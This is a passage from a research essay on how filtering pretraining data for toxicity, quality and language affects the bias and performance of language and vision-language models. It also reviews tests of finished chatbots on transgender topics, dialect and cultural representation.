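Welbl, Glaese and colleagues ran the most direct test for text in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and three more on versions of C4 that left out documents scoring above a threshold on the toxicity classifier Perspective. The filter removed 15% of documents at a threshold of 0.2, 43% at 0.1 and 78% at 0.05. These thresholds were much lower than 0.5, the usual level for calling a text toxic, at which Perspective rates it more likely toxic than not. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed about 25 times as many documents as the usual threshold would have.

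Each model then wrote 25 short continuations of each of 100,000 prompts taken from the web. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

| Training data | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 44% |
| 85% of C4 | 63% | 28% |
| 57% of C4 | 56% | 20% |
| 22% of C4 | 41% | 17% |
| All of C4, with a filter on the output | 31% | 5% |

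Human raters also found less toxicity in the output of the filtered models. Their ratings were a useful check because Perspective had both selected the training text and graded the results, so the models might have improved only by its standard. The last row is for the unfiltered model with a separate classifier checking its output. The program generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that the classifier rated very unlikely to be toxic, or the least toxic one if none passed. This reduced toxic output more than the strictest training filter did, without removing anything from the training data.

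The model trained with the strictest filter was also worse in general, predicting C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues measured this by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be, which means perplexity rose by 19% and about 150%. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may come from training on less text. The team saw no sign that the smaller corpora caused overfitting, but training a model on a random 22% of C4 would have settled whether the amount of text mattered.

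Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering harmed the models' performance more on text about or by some groups than others. They compared the models on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds, and on tweets in African American Language (AAL) and White-aligned English. Filtering raised the loss on all of these texts, most of all for marginalised groups. Sentences about actresses and male actors had nearly equal losses before filtering (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering opened a gap between them. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in AAL were already much harder to predict before filtering, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for White-aligned tweets (perplexities of about 252 and 118), and filtering widened this gap too.

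The same experiment found a benefit for speakers of AAL. When prompted with tweets in AAL, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% of them, by Perspective's rating, and the strictly filtered model for 22%. For White-aligned tweets the figures were 59% and 14%. Human raters, who scored each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), saw no clear difference between the dialects. With strict filtering, their average score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAL prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned ones. They rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so even the larger drop could partly be chance. Still, strict filtering probably made the model less likely to reply to AAL speakers with abuse and also worse at predicting their language.

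Stricter filtering would not necessarily have reduced abuse further. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still flagged to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower that score would increasingly teach the model to avoid the word.

### Detoxifying a model after pretraining

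Researchers can also reduce toxicity without changing the pretraining data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of doing so on GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters. One method, called DAPT, continued the model's training on comments that people had labelled harmless, so that it would lose its tendency to produce toxic text. PPLM used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity during generation, and GeDi used a smaller language model to steer which words it produced. The last method generated ten continuations and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic.

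The test texts included pairs of harmless tweets that said the same thing, one in AAL and one in White-aligned English, so the two sets differed in dialect but not in subject. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAL versions. Detoxification increased this ratio, which approached 400 at GeDi's strongest tested setting. That figure is an extreme case, as the team used only a hundredth of GeDi's default strength for its main comparison. The default was even stronger than the setting that produced the ratio near 400, and it made perplexity nearly infinite.

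PPLM also multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets. The identity tweets had no matching versions, so their topics may explain part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were less relevant, less fluent and worse in style after AAL prompts than after White-aligned ones. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than GPT-2's only half as often when the prompt was in AAL. The comparison used only 50 prompts in each dialect, and workers who don't speak AAL may judge its fluency poorly, so the perplexity results are stronger evidence.

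Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to how the comments were labelled. The four methods work very differently, but all rely on the same dataset to define toxicity, and in such datasets AAL and mentions of minorities are labelled toxic too often. Filtering pretraining data with a classifier trained on similar labels should cause similar damage. Welbl and colleagues' results support this, because they found the same pattern in a model about four times as large when they changed only its pretraining data.

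### Toxicity and quality filters have different effects

Developers usually apply a quality filter as well as a toxicity filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, without its word blocklist, and the Pile, a collection from 22 sources including books, research papers and web pages. They filtered for toxicity using Perspective, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, and for quality using the classifier from Google's PaLM, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the least toxic or the highest-quality text.

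After pretraining, they trained each model further on question answering and tested it on many question datasets. The table shows results for C4 relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, middle | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% |
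| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Toxicity filtering made the models produce toxic text less often, but it also made them worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. Models trained with the inverse toxicity filter recognised toxic text best on every test. A platform that wants a model to detect abuse aimed at minorities could therefore do better with one trained on more toxic text.

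Quality filtering improved the models' recognition of toxicity by about 2% and their question answering in nearly every subject, even though it left less training text. But it also made the models produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents tended to have better quality scores than less toxic ones, and that books in particular combined well-edited prose with profanity and sex. This can't fully explain the increase in toxic output, because removing the highest-quality text also increased it.

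Questions drawn from books were an exception to the gains. Scores on them fell by up to 6.7% as the quality filter tightened, even though its classifier had used books as examples of good writing. The experiment did not measure results by dialect or social group, so it cannot show whether quality filtering made results worse for some groups while improving the average.

### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

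Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this finding further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus 0 to 25% text from the message board 4chan. They trained each version twice.

Their reasoning starts from how a model represents ideas internally. A model has more features to keep track of (such as toxicity, politeness or the subject of sport) than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions that represent different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

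E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other features j

where v_i and v_j are the directions of the two features, as vectors of length 1. Pushing a model's activity away from toxicity by an amount a also changes feature j by a × (v_i · v_j). If toxicity overlaps with, say, informality, suppressing one will suppress the other. In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature became less entangled as its examples became more common in the training data. They therefore expected that a model which had seen more toxic text would represent toxicity more separately.

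Results from the larger models gave some support to this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of single attention heads, the components a model uses to relate words to one another. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on C4 alone, and more of them reached high accuracy. This matters for steering, which shifts the activity of only the heads that detect toxicity best.

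Without steering, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text. With steering, toxic output fell as the share of 4chan data rose, then increased again. Steering these models also gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than several other methods, including further training on approved answers. Li and colleagues say that 25% 4chan data is far too much and that they included it only to make sure they tested beyond the best amount.

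The result is evidence against removing all toxic text, but it is weaker evidence about the groups whose harmless writing filters remove, because 4chan posts are not a substitute for conversation in AAL or advice on gay men's health. The benefit also depends on steering, and anyone who obtains such a model's weights can run it without steering, which makes it more toxic than a model trained on C4 alone. Other methods keep toxic text but label or rewrite it, which may avoid some of this problem.

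### Training only on English captions

Experiments on image data have mostly tested language and quality filters, after researchers had already removed explicit or sensitive material from every version. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the common practice of keeping only pictures with English captions. They used the "Base" size of SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does. One version learned from English captions only, another from captions in all languages, and a third from the same worldwide pictures with every caption machine-translated into English. All versions trained on 10 billion examples, and the team repeated each three times with different random starting points.

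| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only model sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for similar Western ones, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. Dollar Street contains photographs of ordinary objects from homes in 63 countries and records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from the poorest homes (up to $200 a month) and 62.4% from the richest (over $1,998). Training on worldwide pictures with translated captions narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose for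 photographs from South America and Africa and fell for those from North America and Europe.

Removing the language filter alone barely changed results on household items. Most of the gain also required translation, probably because the test used English names for the objects. Scores on the landmark test rose by 2.3 points without translation and 5.6 with it.

The versions differed much more in another test, in which a simple classifier used only the model's representation of a picture to predict where it came from. With up to 25 examples per country from GeoDE, its accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only model and 37.1% with the model trained on all languages. The test uses no captions, so the difference shows that the language filter changed what visual information the model captured. Predicting a photograph's country is a rather indirect measure of benefit to the people there, though,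 because a model can fail at it and still recognise their cooking pots.

Pouget and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. A model trained on worldwide pictures for five sixths of the time, then on English captions for the rest, scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. The ImageNet score was practically the same as the English-only model's, and the landmarks score was two points better. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout in the same proportions gave 68.9% on ImageNet and 49.7% on landmarks. A developer can therefore recover some, but not all, of the worldwide performance without losing accuracy on ImageNet.

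### CLIP filtering and a hundred billion images

The English-only filter changes both language and geography, so it can't show what a quality filter does. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained larger SigLIP models (size "L") on three sets of five billion English image-text pairs: a random sample, pairs that CLIP rated as good matches, and pairs chosen by a classifier that the team had trained on multilingual web data. The sets were the same size and all in English, so differences between the models should come from the filters.

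The table shows error rates after the models had seen 30 billion examples, so lower is better.

| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 37.0% | 34.0% | 36.2% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Household items | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Country of a household photo, from ten examples each | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

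The CLIP filter improved results on the Western benchmarks and worsened them on the worldwide ones, most of all in guessing a photograph's country. This is the closest thing to a test of how the removal rates in DataComp affect a trained model. The other filter had the best result of the three on household items and by far the worst on landmarks. Because the two filters had such different effects, knowing only that a dataset went through "quality filtering" is not enough to predict which abilities a model will lose.

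Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering hurts fairness, but their detailed results are mixed. With the CLIP filter, the error rate on household items rose from 67.0% to 67.9% for the poorest homes and from 34.3% to 37.8% for the richest. The gap between rich and poor narrowed because the model got worse for everyone, especially for the rich. The CLIP-filtered model also had a weaker tendency than the random-sample model to match pictures with the word "male" over "female", or the reverse. It made slightly more errors in labelling apparent gender and slightly fewer in labelling apparent race.

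The main experiment tested the effect of dataset size. The team collected 100 billion pairs without language or quality filters, and trained models on all of them or on random samples of one billion and 10 billion. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the one with 10 billion pairs used each pair ten times. For the largest model, with about 600 million parameters, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs cut the ImageNet error only from 25.6% to 24.9%, while the error in predicting the country of a household photo fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Performance improved significantly on the cultural benchmarks but did not change significantly on the Western benchmarks as a whole.

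Rare languages also gained more than common ones. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, so a billion pairs contain about 360,000 in Telugu and 100 billion contain 36 million. A dataset large enough to train a model that does well on ImageNet may still contain very little about a small culture, and a filter that keeps a few percent of the pairs leaves even less.

More data did not correct gender stereotypes. The largest model matched a random picture with "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 87% after 100 billion, and its associations between gender and occupation did not weaken. Differences in accuracy between regions shrank from 10 to 100 billion pairs in all three sizes of model. Wang and colleagues say the extra data also reduced the gap between income groups, but that gap shrank slightly in two sizes and grew slightly in the third, which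 is weak evidence of any change.

### Models trained on the two LAION collections

Larger collections can also bring in more hostile material. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested this with 14 CLIP-style models that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M or the larger LAION-2B-en. They showed each model 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the model chose the best match from eight descriptions: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

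The table shows the share of men each model labelled "criminal" after training on LAION-400M and after training on LAION-2B-en. The small models have about 150 million parameters and the large one has 428 million.

| Men in the portraits | Small model, B-32 | Small model, B-16 | Large model, L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
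| White | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

Training on the larger collection made the small models less likely to label men as criminals, but it made the large model much more likely to do so. Birhane and colleagues emphasise the large model, for which they report increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These are percentage-point increases, and the label became about six times as common for Black men.

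However, almost all of the increase for Black men came from another hostile label. "Suspicious person" fell by about 65 points while "criminal" rose by 63, and "human being" hardly changed. The large model trained on the smaller collection had already given most of these men a hostile label. For women the change was more clearly for the worse, since "human being" fell by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that, in an earlier test with the same portraits, the share of all people labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%.

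These results show that the models had learned hostile associations with faces, and that Black and Latino men were affected most. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size. LAION used a lower CLIP threshold for the larger dataset, and the models differed in training details such as batch size. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. Hateful captions were only slightly more common in the larger dataset, a difference that seems too small to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

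Other comparisons are inconclusive. Girrbach and colleagues report that an earlier study found that moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the gender skew of such models and increased their racial skew. Wang and colleagues varied only the amount of data, by taking random samples of one source, and found no consistent effect on gender bias. Their design isolates the effect of size better, but they did not test whether the models associated race with crime.

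### Why standard benchmarks miss these losses

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of pictures from a few Western countries. An English-only filter raises scores on these tests because it removes pictures that seldom help with them and leaves more training time for those that do. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, the filter raised the ImageNet score by 2.1 points compared with the translated worldwide data, but lowered the landmark score by 5.6 points. A developer who chose data by ImageNet alone would therefore have rejected the model that worked better for most of the world. Across more than 40 models, they found that higher scores on Western-oriented tests generally went with lower scores on culturally diverse ones.

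Adding languages to a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this. Crossmodal-3600 has pictures from regions where 36 languages are spoken, with captions by native speakers. Yet the three versions of SigLIP did equally well on it when the captions were in English or translated into English. Pouget and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from outside the West. Cars appeared in 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world.

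With text, the main problem is that a large drop in performance on a rare dialect barely changes an average. If a share s of a benchmark's questions is in some dialect and accuracy on them falls by d points, the overall score falls by s × d points. If one question in a thousand is in AAL, a 30-point fall on those questions lowers the overall score by 0.03 points, which is too small to notice beside the 2.5% gain that Longpre and colleagues got from mild quality filtering. Average loss on held-out web text has the same weakness. Documents labelled AAL make up about 0.07% of C4, so if they are of average length, raising the loss on them by 0.5 raises the average by only 0.00035.

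Reporting loss separately for each group is better, but it can still miss serious damage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that check a model's output. If such a filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε, then the filtered model gives every text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−(1/n) ln ε

If an output filter rejects 99% of what the model writes about actresses, ε is 0.01, and the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. Users would almost never see a text about an actress, yet the measured loss would barely change. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though a large gap is still good evidence of harm.

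### How strong is the case for strict filtering?

A developer can make a good case for strict filtering. Much of the abuse on the web targets marginalised groups, so they have the most to gain from a model that produces less of it. Filtering also changes what the model learns. Li and colleagues cite research finding that later corrections mostly bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text rather than remove it, so users can often restore the toxic behaviour. A model trained on little abuse has less of this behaviour to restore, which matters especially when the developer publishes the weights and can't control how people run it.

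Quality filtering usually makes models more capable. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), the French accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters rose by 6% between the lowest and highest levels of filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus than after one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one. This answers the worry that languages with less text have too little to discard any, at least for a language with as much text as German. A more capable model may also serve a minority's members better overall, even if it is relatively weaker in their dialect.

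Welbl and colleagues' results may also overstate the harm done by ordinary toxicity filters, because their filters removed 15% to 78% of documents. The developers of Apertus removed 5% of documents in each language they filtered. At Longpre and colleagues' mildest toxicity threshold, which removed 2% of the data, question answering did not get worse. Nobody measured whether a mild filter spares AAL, but the harm to marginalised groups probably shrinks as less text is removed.

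Thresholds are hard to compare between studies, however, because the same threshold can remove much more from one version of a corpus than from another. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 by filtering out everything that Perspective scored above 0.5, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored that high. The blocklist may account for much of the difference. Longpre and colleagues had kept the documents it would have removed, which are long and hold about a fifth of the text. If their 24% refers to text and not to documents, the two figures may be compatible.

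Whether quality filtering helps also depends on how much computing power a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard filtered versions of Common Crawl with the unfiltered pool. Models trained on the filtered versions did better at first, but with enough computing power the model trained on the unfiltered pool beat them all. Small models with short training runs need filtered data, while larger ones seem able to learn from poor pages without much harm. The German result is consistent with this because it covers limited model sizes and amounts of computing power.

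If the finding holds for the largest models, the developers with the most computing power have the least to gain from strict quality filters and could keep informal and dialect writing with little loss in performance. But the comparison covers only average performance, so it does not show whether the unfiltered model also works better for AAL speakers or produces more abuse aimed at them. The experiments that measured both, by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, date from 2021.

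## Observation of finished models, and what affected people say

Training experiments can isolate the effect of the data, but they have used small, mostly old language models. Researchers and journalists have therefore also tested finished models, including the chatbots people use every day. These tests measure what users receive, but each answer reflects the combined effects of the web crawl, the filters, later training, the developer's instructions and any moderation.

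### Chatbots' answers about transgender people

In 2026 the British LGBTQIA+ news outlet QueerAF put 168 questions about transgender people to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Readers had suggested many of the themes, which included history, safety, healthcare and politics. Parsons reports in *Trans people framed as medical or legal issues* (2026) that 94% of the 504 answers contained at least one legal or medical term, such as a reference to the Equality Act or the NHS.

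The headline describes this as "framing" trans people as a medical or legal issue, which is a much stronger claim. A long answer can easily contain one such term. If these terms appear at random in one sentence out of ten, a 25-sentence answer has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9^25) of containing at least one. Many of the questions were also about law or healthcare. Asking the same models similar questions about another group, such as adoptive parents, would show whether 94% is unusually high.

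QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) reports that four in five answers were fully accurate and two thirds contained nothing acutely harmful. These fairly favourable ratings surprised the outlet. The remaining third, about 170 answers, contained something its researchers considered acutely harmful. In one test, the researchers posed as a mother whose child's school had told the child to use either the toilet for their birth sex or a separate one. Gemini called this normal and advised her to make sure the separate toilet was practical rather than object to the rule.

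QueerAF's main complaint is about the answers' sources. *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms drew on the Cass Review, a review of NHS gender care for young people, and that only a handful mentioned it is disputed. QueerAF calls the review widely discredited, but NHS England commissioned it and has acted on it, so citing it is not in itself a mistake. The lead researcher, Chloe Turner, argues that answers based on such sources can be accurate and still distorted, because they leave out what trans people know about their own lives.

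Quality filters could produce this pattern by keeping court reports and newspaper articles and removing personal posts. But British coverage of trans people is largely about law and medicine, so a model trained on unfiltered text might answer the same way. Developers may also train chatbots to rely on official sources for contested subjects.

### Judgements based on dialect

Linguists test for prejudice about speech by presenting the same message in two varieties of a language and asking people to judge the speaker, and researchers now run this test on language models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, in which models described African Americans fairly favourably when the prompt named their race, but made negative judgements when only the use of African American Language (AAL) implied it. The gap was especially large in models trained with human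 feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training seems to have changed what the models openly wrote about race without removing their associations with the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the test to judgements about housing and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related both to race and to the prestige of the language variety, so the problem is not confined to African Americans.

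The bias researchers find also depends on how they prompt the model. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, measured which stereotyped traits models associated with tweets that had the same meaning in AAL and standard English. The bias was larger when a prompt contained both versions, and larger still when it named the dialects. By contrast, annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Further training reduced the models' bias for some traits when prompts contained one tweet at a time, but did so less consistently when they contained both versions.

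Filters may contribute to this bias, since AAL is scarce in pretraining corpora and some of what remains is imitation. But the bias could also come from well-edited text that disparages the dialect, or from reward models that give AAL lower scores.

### Places and people that models leave out

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, studied how two older Google models represented the world's cities. They had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three raters marked the themes in each. European and North American cities scored highest for culture, while nine of the ten lowest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. By majority vote, the raters found that only 21% of the descriptions of African cities mentioned culture. One of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so that prompt alone could account for nearly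 all of the 21%.

In the other experiment, the researchers gave PaLM 2 seven requests, such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", and collected 280 answers. An answer could name several cities.

| Region | Answers naming a city there | Most common city in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London |
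| North America | 21.8% | New York |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | Sydney |
| Western, Central and Eastern Africa | 0% | None |

The model mentioned Southern Asia mainly to people who wanted a spiritual journey. In Northern Europe, the model named only London, so it also left out places such as Copenhagen and Edinburgh.

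Whether this counts as erasure depends on what the answers should have contained. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that anyone who claims erasure has to specify a better alternative and the knowledge the text should reflect. For example, a summary doesn't erase people's nationalities if the original document never mentioned them. For travel advice, the standard could be equal attention to every region, attention in proportion to population, or a match with what travellers want. Australia and New Zealand do badly by the first standard but not necessarily by the second. Never recommending a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa is hard to defend by any of the three standards. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Schwöbel and others, which measured "geographic erasure" by how often generated text mentioned different regions.

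A group can disappear from answers even if the model has learned plenty about it. When a model chooses its next token, a setting called temperature, T, changes the probability p_i of each option to

p′_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 makes likely options even more likely. Qadri and colleagues used 0.7 for the travel questions. If the model had assigned Paris 50 times the probability of Nairobi, this setting would have raised the ratio to about 270, without any change to the training data.

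In *AI is making the world straighter* (2026), Ball describes how *Gay Times* asked ChatGPT ten times for a photorealistic picture of a happy couple kissing on holiday. All ten couples appeared straight, and all 20 people appeared white. Ten pictures are too few to show that same-sex couples are under-represented. If one couple in 20 were same-sex, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten pictures. It is more striking that everyone appeared white, because the prompt specified "somewhere in the world". The man stood on the left and held the camera in every picture, which suggests that the system kept producing one typical scene instead of a range of couples.

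### How later training changes a model's bias

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and then on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, measured bias at each of these stages. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama and two of Pythia, an open research model. Each had four versions: the pretrained model, one further trained on conversations, one on preferences, and one on both.

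The models continued 90,000 sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier flagged continuations as portraying the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it flagged continuations about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than those about binary ones.

| Model | Pretrained only | With conversations | With preferences | With both |
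|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All four versions of Llama 13B had the same pretraining corpus, so a filter on that corpus can't explain why the gap grew from 3.9 to 13.1 points. Someone who tested only the last version might have attributed the whole gap to the corpus. In Pythia 2.8B, by contrast, the full gap was already present after pretraining.

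Ovalle and colleagues report that preference training alone significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models, but the reduction for Llama 7B was only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The classifier also labels a broad range of text as negative portrayal. In one example, a bigender person fears that her bosses will fire her if they find out, a detail that could also appear in a sympathetic story about discrimination. When the researchers read continuations that had become much more negative, they found that hardship and social rejection were among the most common themes.

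They also looked at what preference training itself had taught the models, using the ratio

r = log [ P_after(sentence) / P_before(sentence) ]

which is higher the more the training raised a sentence's probability. They compared r for 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, in which one was about a gender-diverse identity and the other about a binary one. The gender-diverse version had the higher ratio in 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no difference. This is evidence that preference training can reinforce stigma, but it doesn't show which sentence the model is more likely to write. A rise from one in a million to three in a million gives a higher ratio than a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, although the latter sentence remains hundreds of times as likely.

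The preference data is one possible cause. A search for words such as "transgender" and "non binary" found about 1,300 examples, most of them from Reddit discussions, including arguments over transgender athletes. Other examples contained insults, to teach the model to refuse them. Ovalle and colleagues suspect that such material does harm when developers reuse it as example conversations, because the model is then trained on only the preferred answer, without the worse one for comparison. They did not test this by retraining the models without the material.

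A developer's policy can also change a model's answers. In April 2025 Meta announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues. That month the US advocacy group GLAAD asked the new Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction". The model listed conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation, among the approaches that some people explore. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) attributes this answer to "both-sidesism".

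The timing fits, but GLAAD also points out that promoters of conversion therapy themselves use the phrase "unwanted same-sex attraction". Most web pages containing the phrase may therefore favour the practice, and a model could have learned the association in pretraining. A toxicity filter would probably not remove such pages if they were politely written. The model's one answer is consistent with any of these explanations.

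### What access would make the link testable

GLAAD argues that without more disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have corrected the biases found in earlier models. Ovalle and colleagues ask developers to release the model that later training starts from, the preference data, the reward model and the training procedure. These would help to separate the effects of later training from those of pretraining, but would not show which documents the filters removed.

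Testing for a filter's effect would also require access to the pretrained model, without system instructions, web search or moderation. If a bias in the finished product is absent from the pretrained model, later training or the product's settings are the more likely cause. If the pretrained model has the bias too, researchers would need the corpus from before and after filtering, or at least removal rates that the company calculated by a published method. Proving that the filter caused the bias would still require training two models that differ only in the filter, giving both the same later training, and asking them the same questions.

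Much of this is possible with openly documented models such as Olmo. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only the companies that make them could do it. They could run the comparison on smaller models and publish the results without releasing the data, but outsiders would have to trust their account.

### What affected people want

In 2025 the US nonprofit LGBT Tech polled 1,286 LGBTQ+ adults about their digital lives, including their views on AI. The table shows the share who were concerned about each risk, as LGBT Tech reports in *Bias, Privacy, and Promise*.

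| Concern about AI | LGBTQ+ adults | Transgender adults |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in content moderation | 71% | 94% |
| Spread of misinformation | 73% | 89% |
| Loss of privacy | 72% | 86% |
| Replacing human oversight in safety systems | 73% | 95% |

Respondents were also hopeful. Seventy-three percent thought AI could help LGBTQ+ people find accurate information, and 65% thought it could help combat harassment and hate speech. A separate national survey, reported in The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI*, found that nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes to AI of the groups it compared.

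These results show demand for accurate answers and fair moderation, but they don't show how a corpus should be filtered. Respondents to the LGBT Tech survey didn't have to choose between more abuse in the training data and less of their own community's writing. The students who judged the sentences in Stranisci and colleagues' study did at least have to decide which text to keep.

In its framework, GLAAD asks for both protection and inclusion. It wants training data that reflects LGBTQ people's lives, regular updates so that models recognise new slurs, and moderation that stops harassment without suppressing harmless posts. It also wants people to make the final decision where moderation could cause harm, which is feasible for disputed posts on a platform but not for billions of web pages. Teaching a model to recognise new slurs requires examples, so developers can meet that request more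 easily if they keep some hostile text.

Speakers of AAL may want a model to understand their dialect without wanting it to reply in that dialect. *Finding A Voice* (2025) compared chatbots that used AAL with others that used standard English. The AAL versions did no better in written conversations, even among AAL speakers, but participants preferred an African American voice in spoken ones. Participants judged other people's conversations with the chatbots, so they might react differently when talking to one themselves.

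A model can also use the dialect when nobody has asked it to. In *Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write conversations in which a patient with heart failure spoke AAL and a health educator spoke standard English. The educator sometimes slipped into AAL, which the researchers warn could seem disrespectful from someone who doesn't speak it. One option put to participants in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) was a manual setting, which would let users choose whether the model uses the dialect. A model that replies in standard English still has to understand questions asked in AAL, so none of this justifies removing AAL from training data.

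### Consent and surveillance

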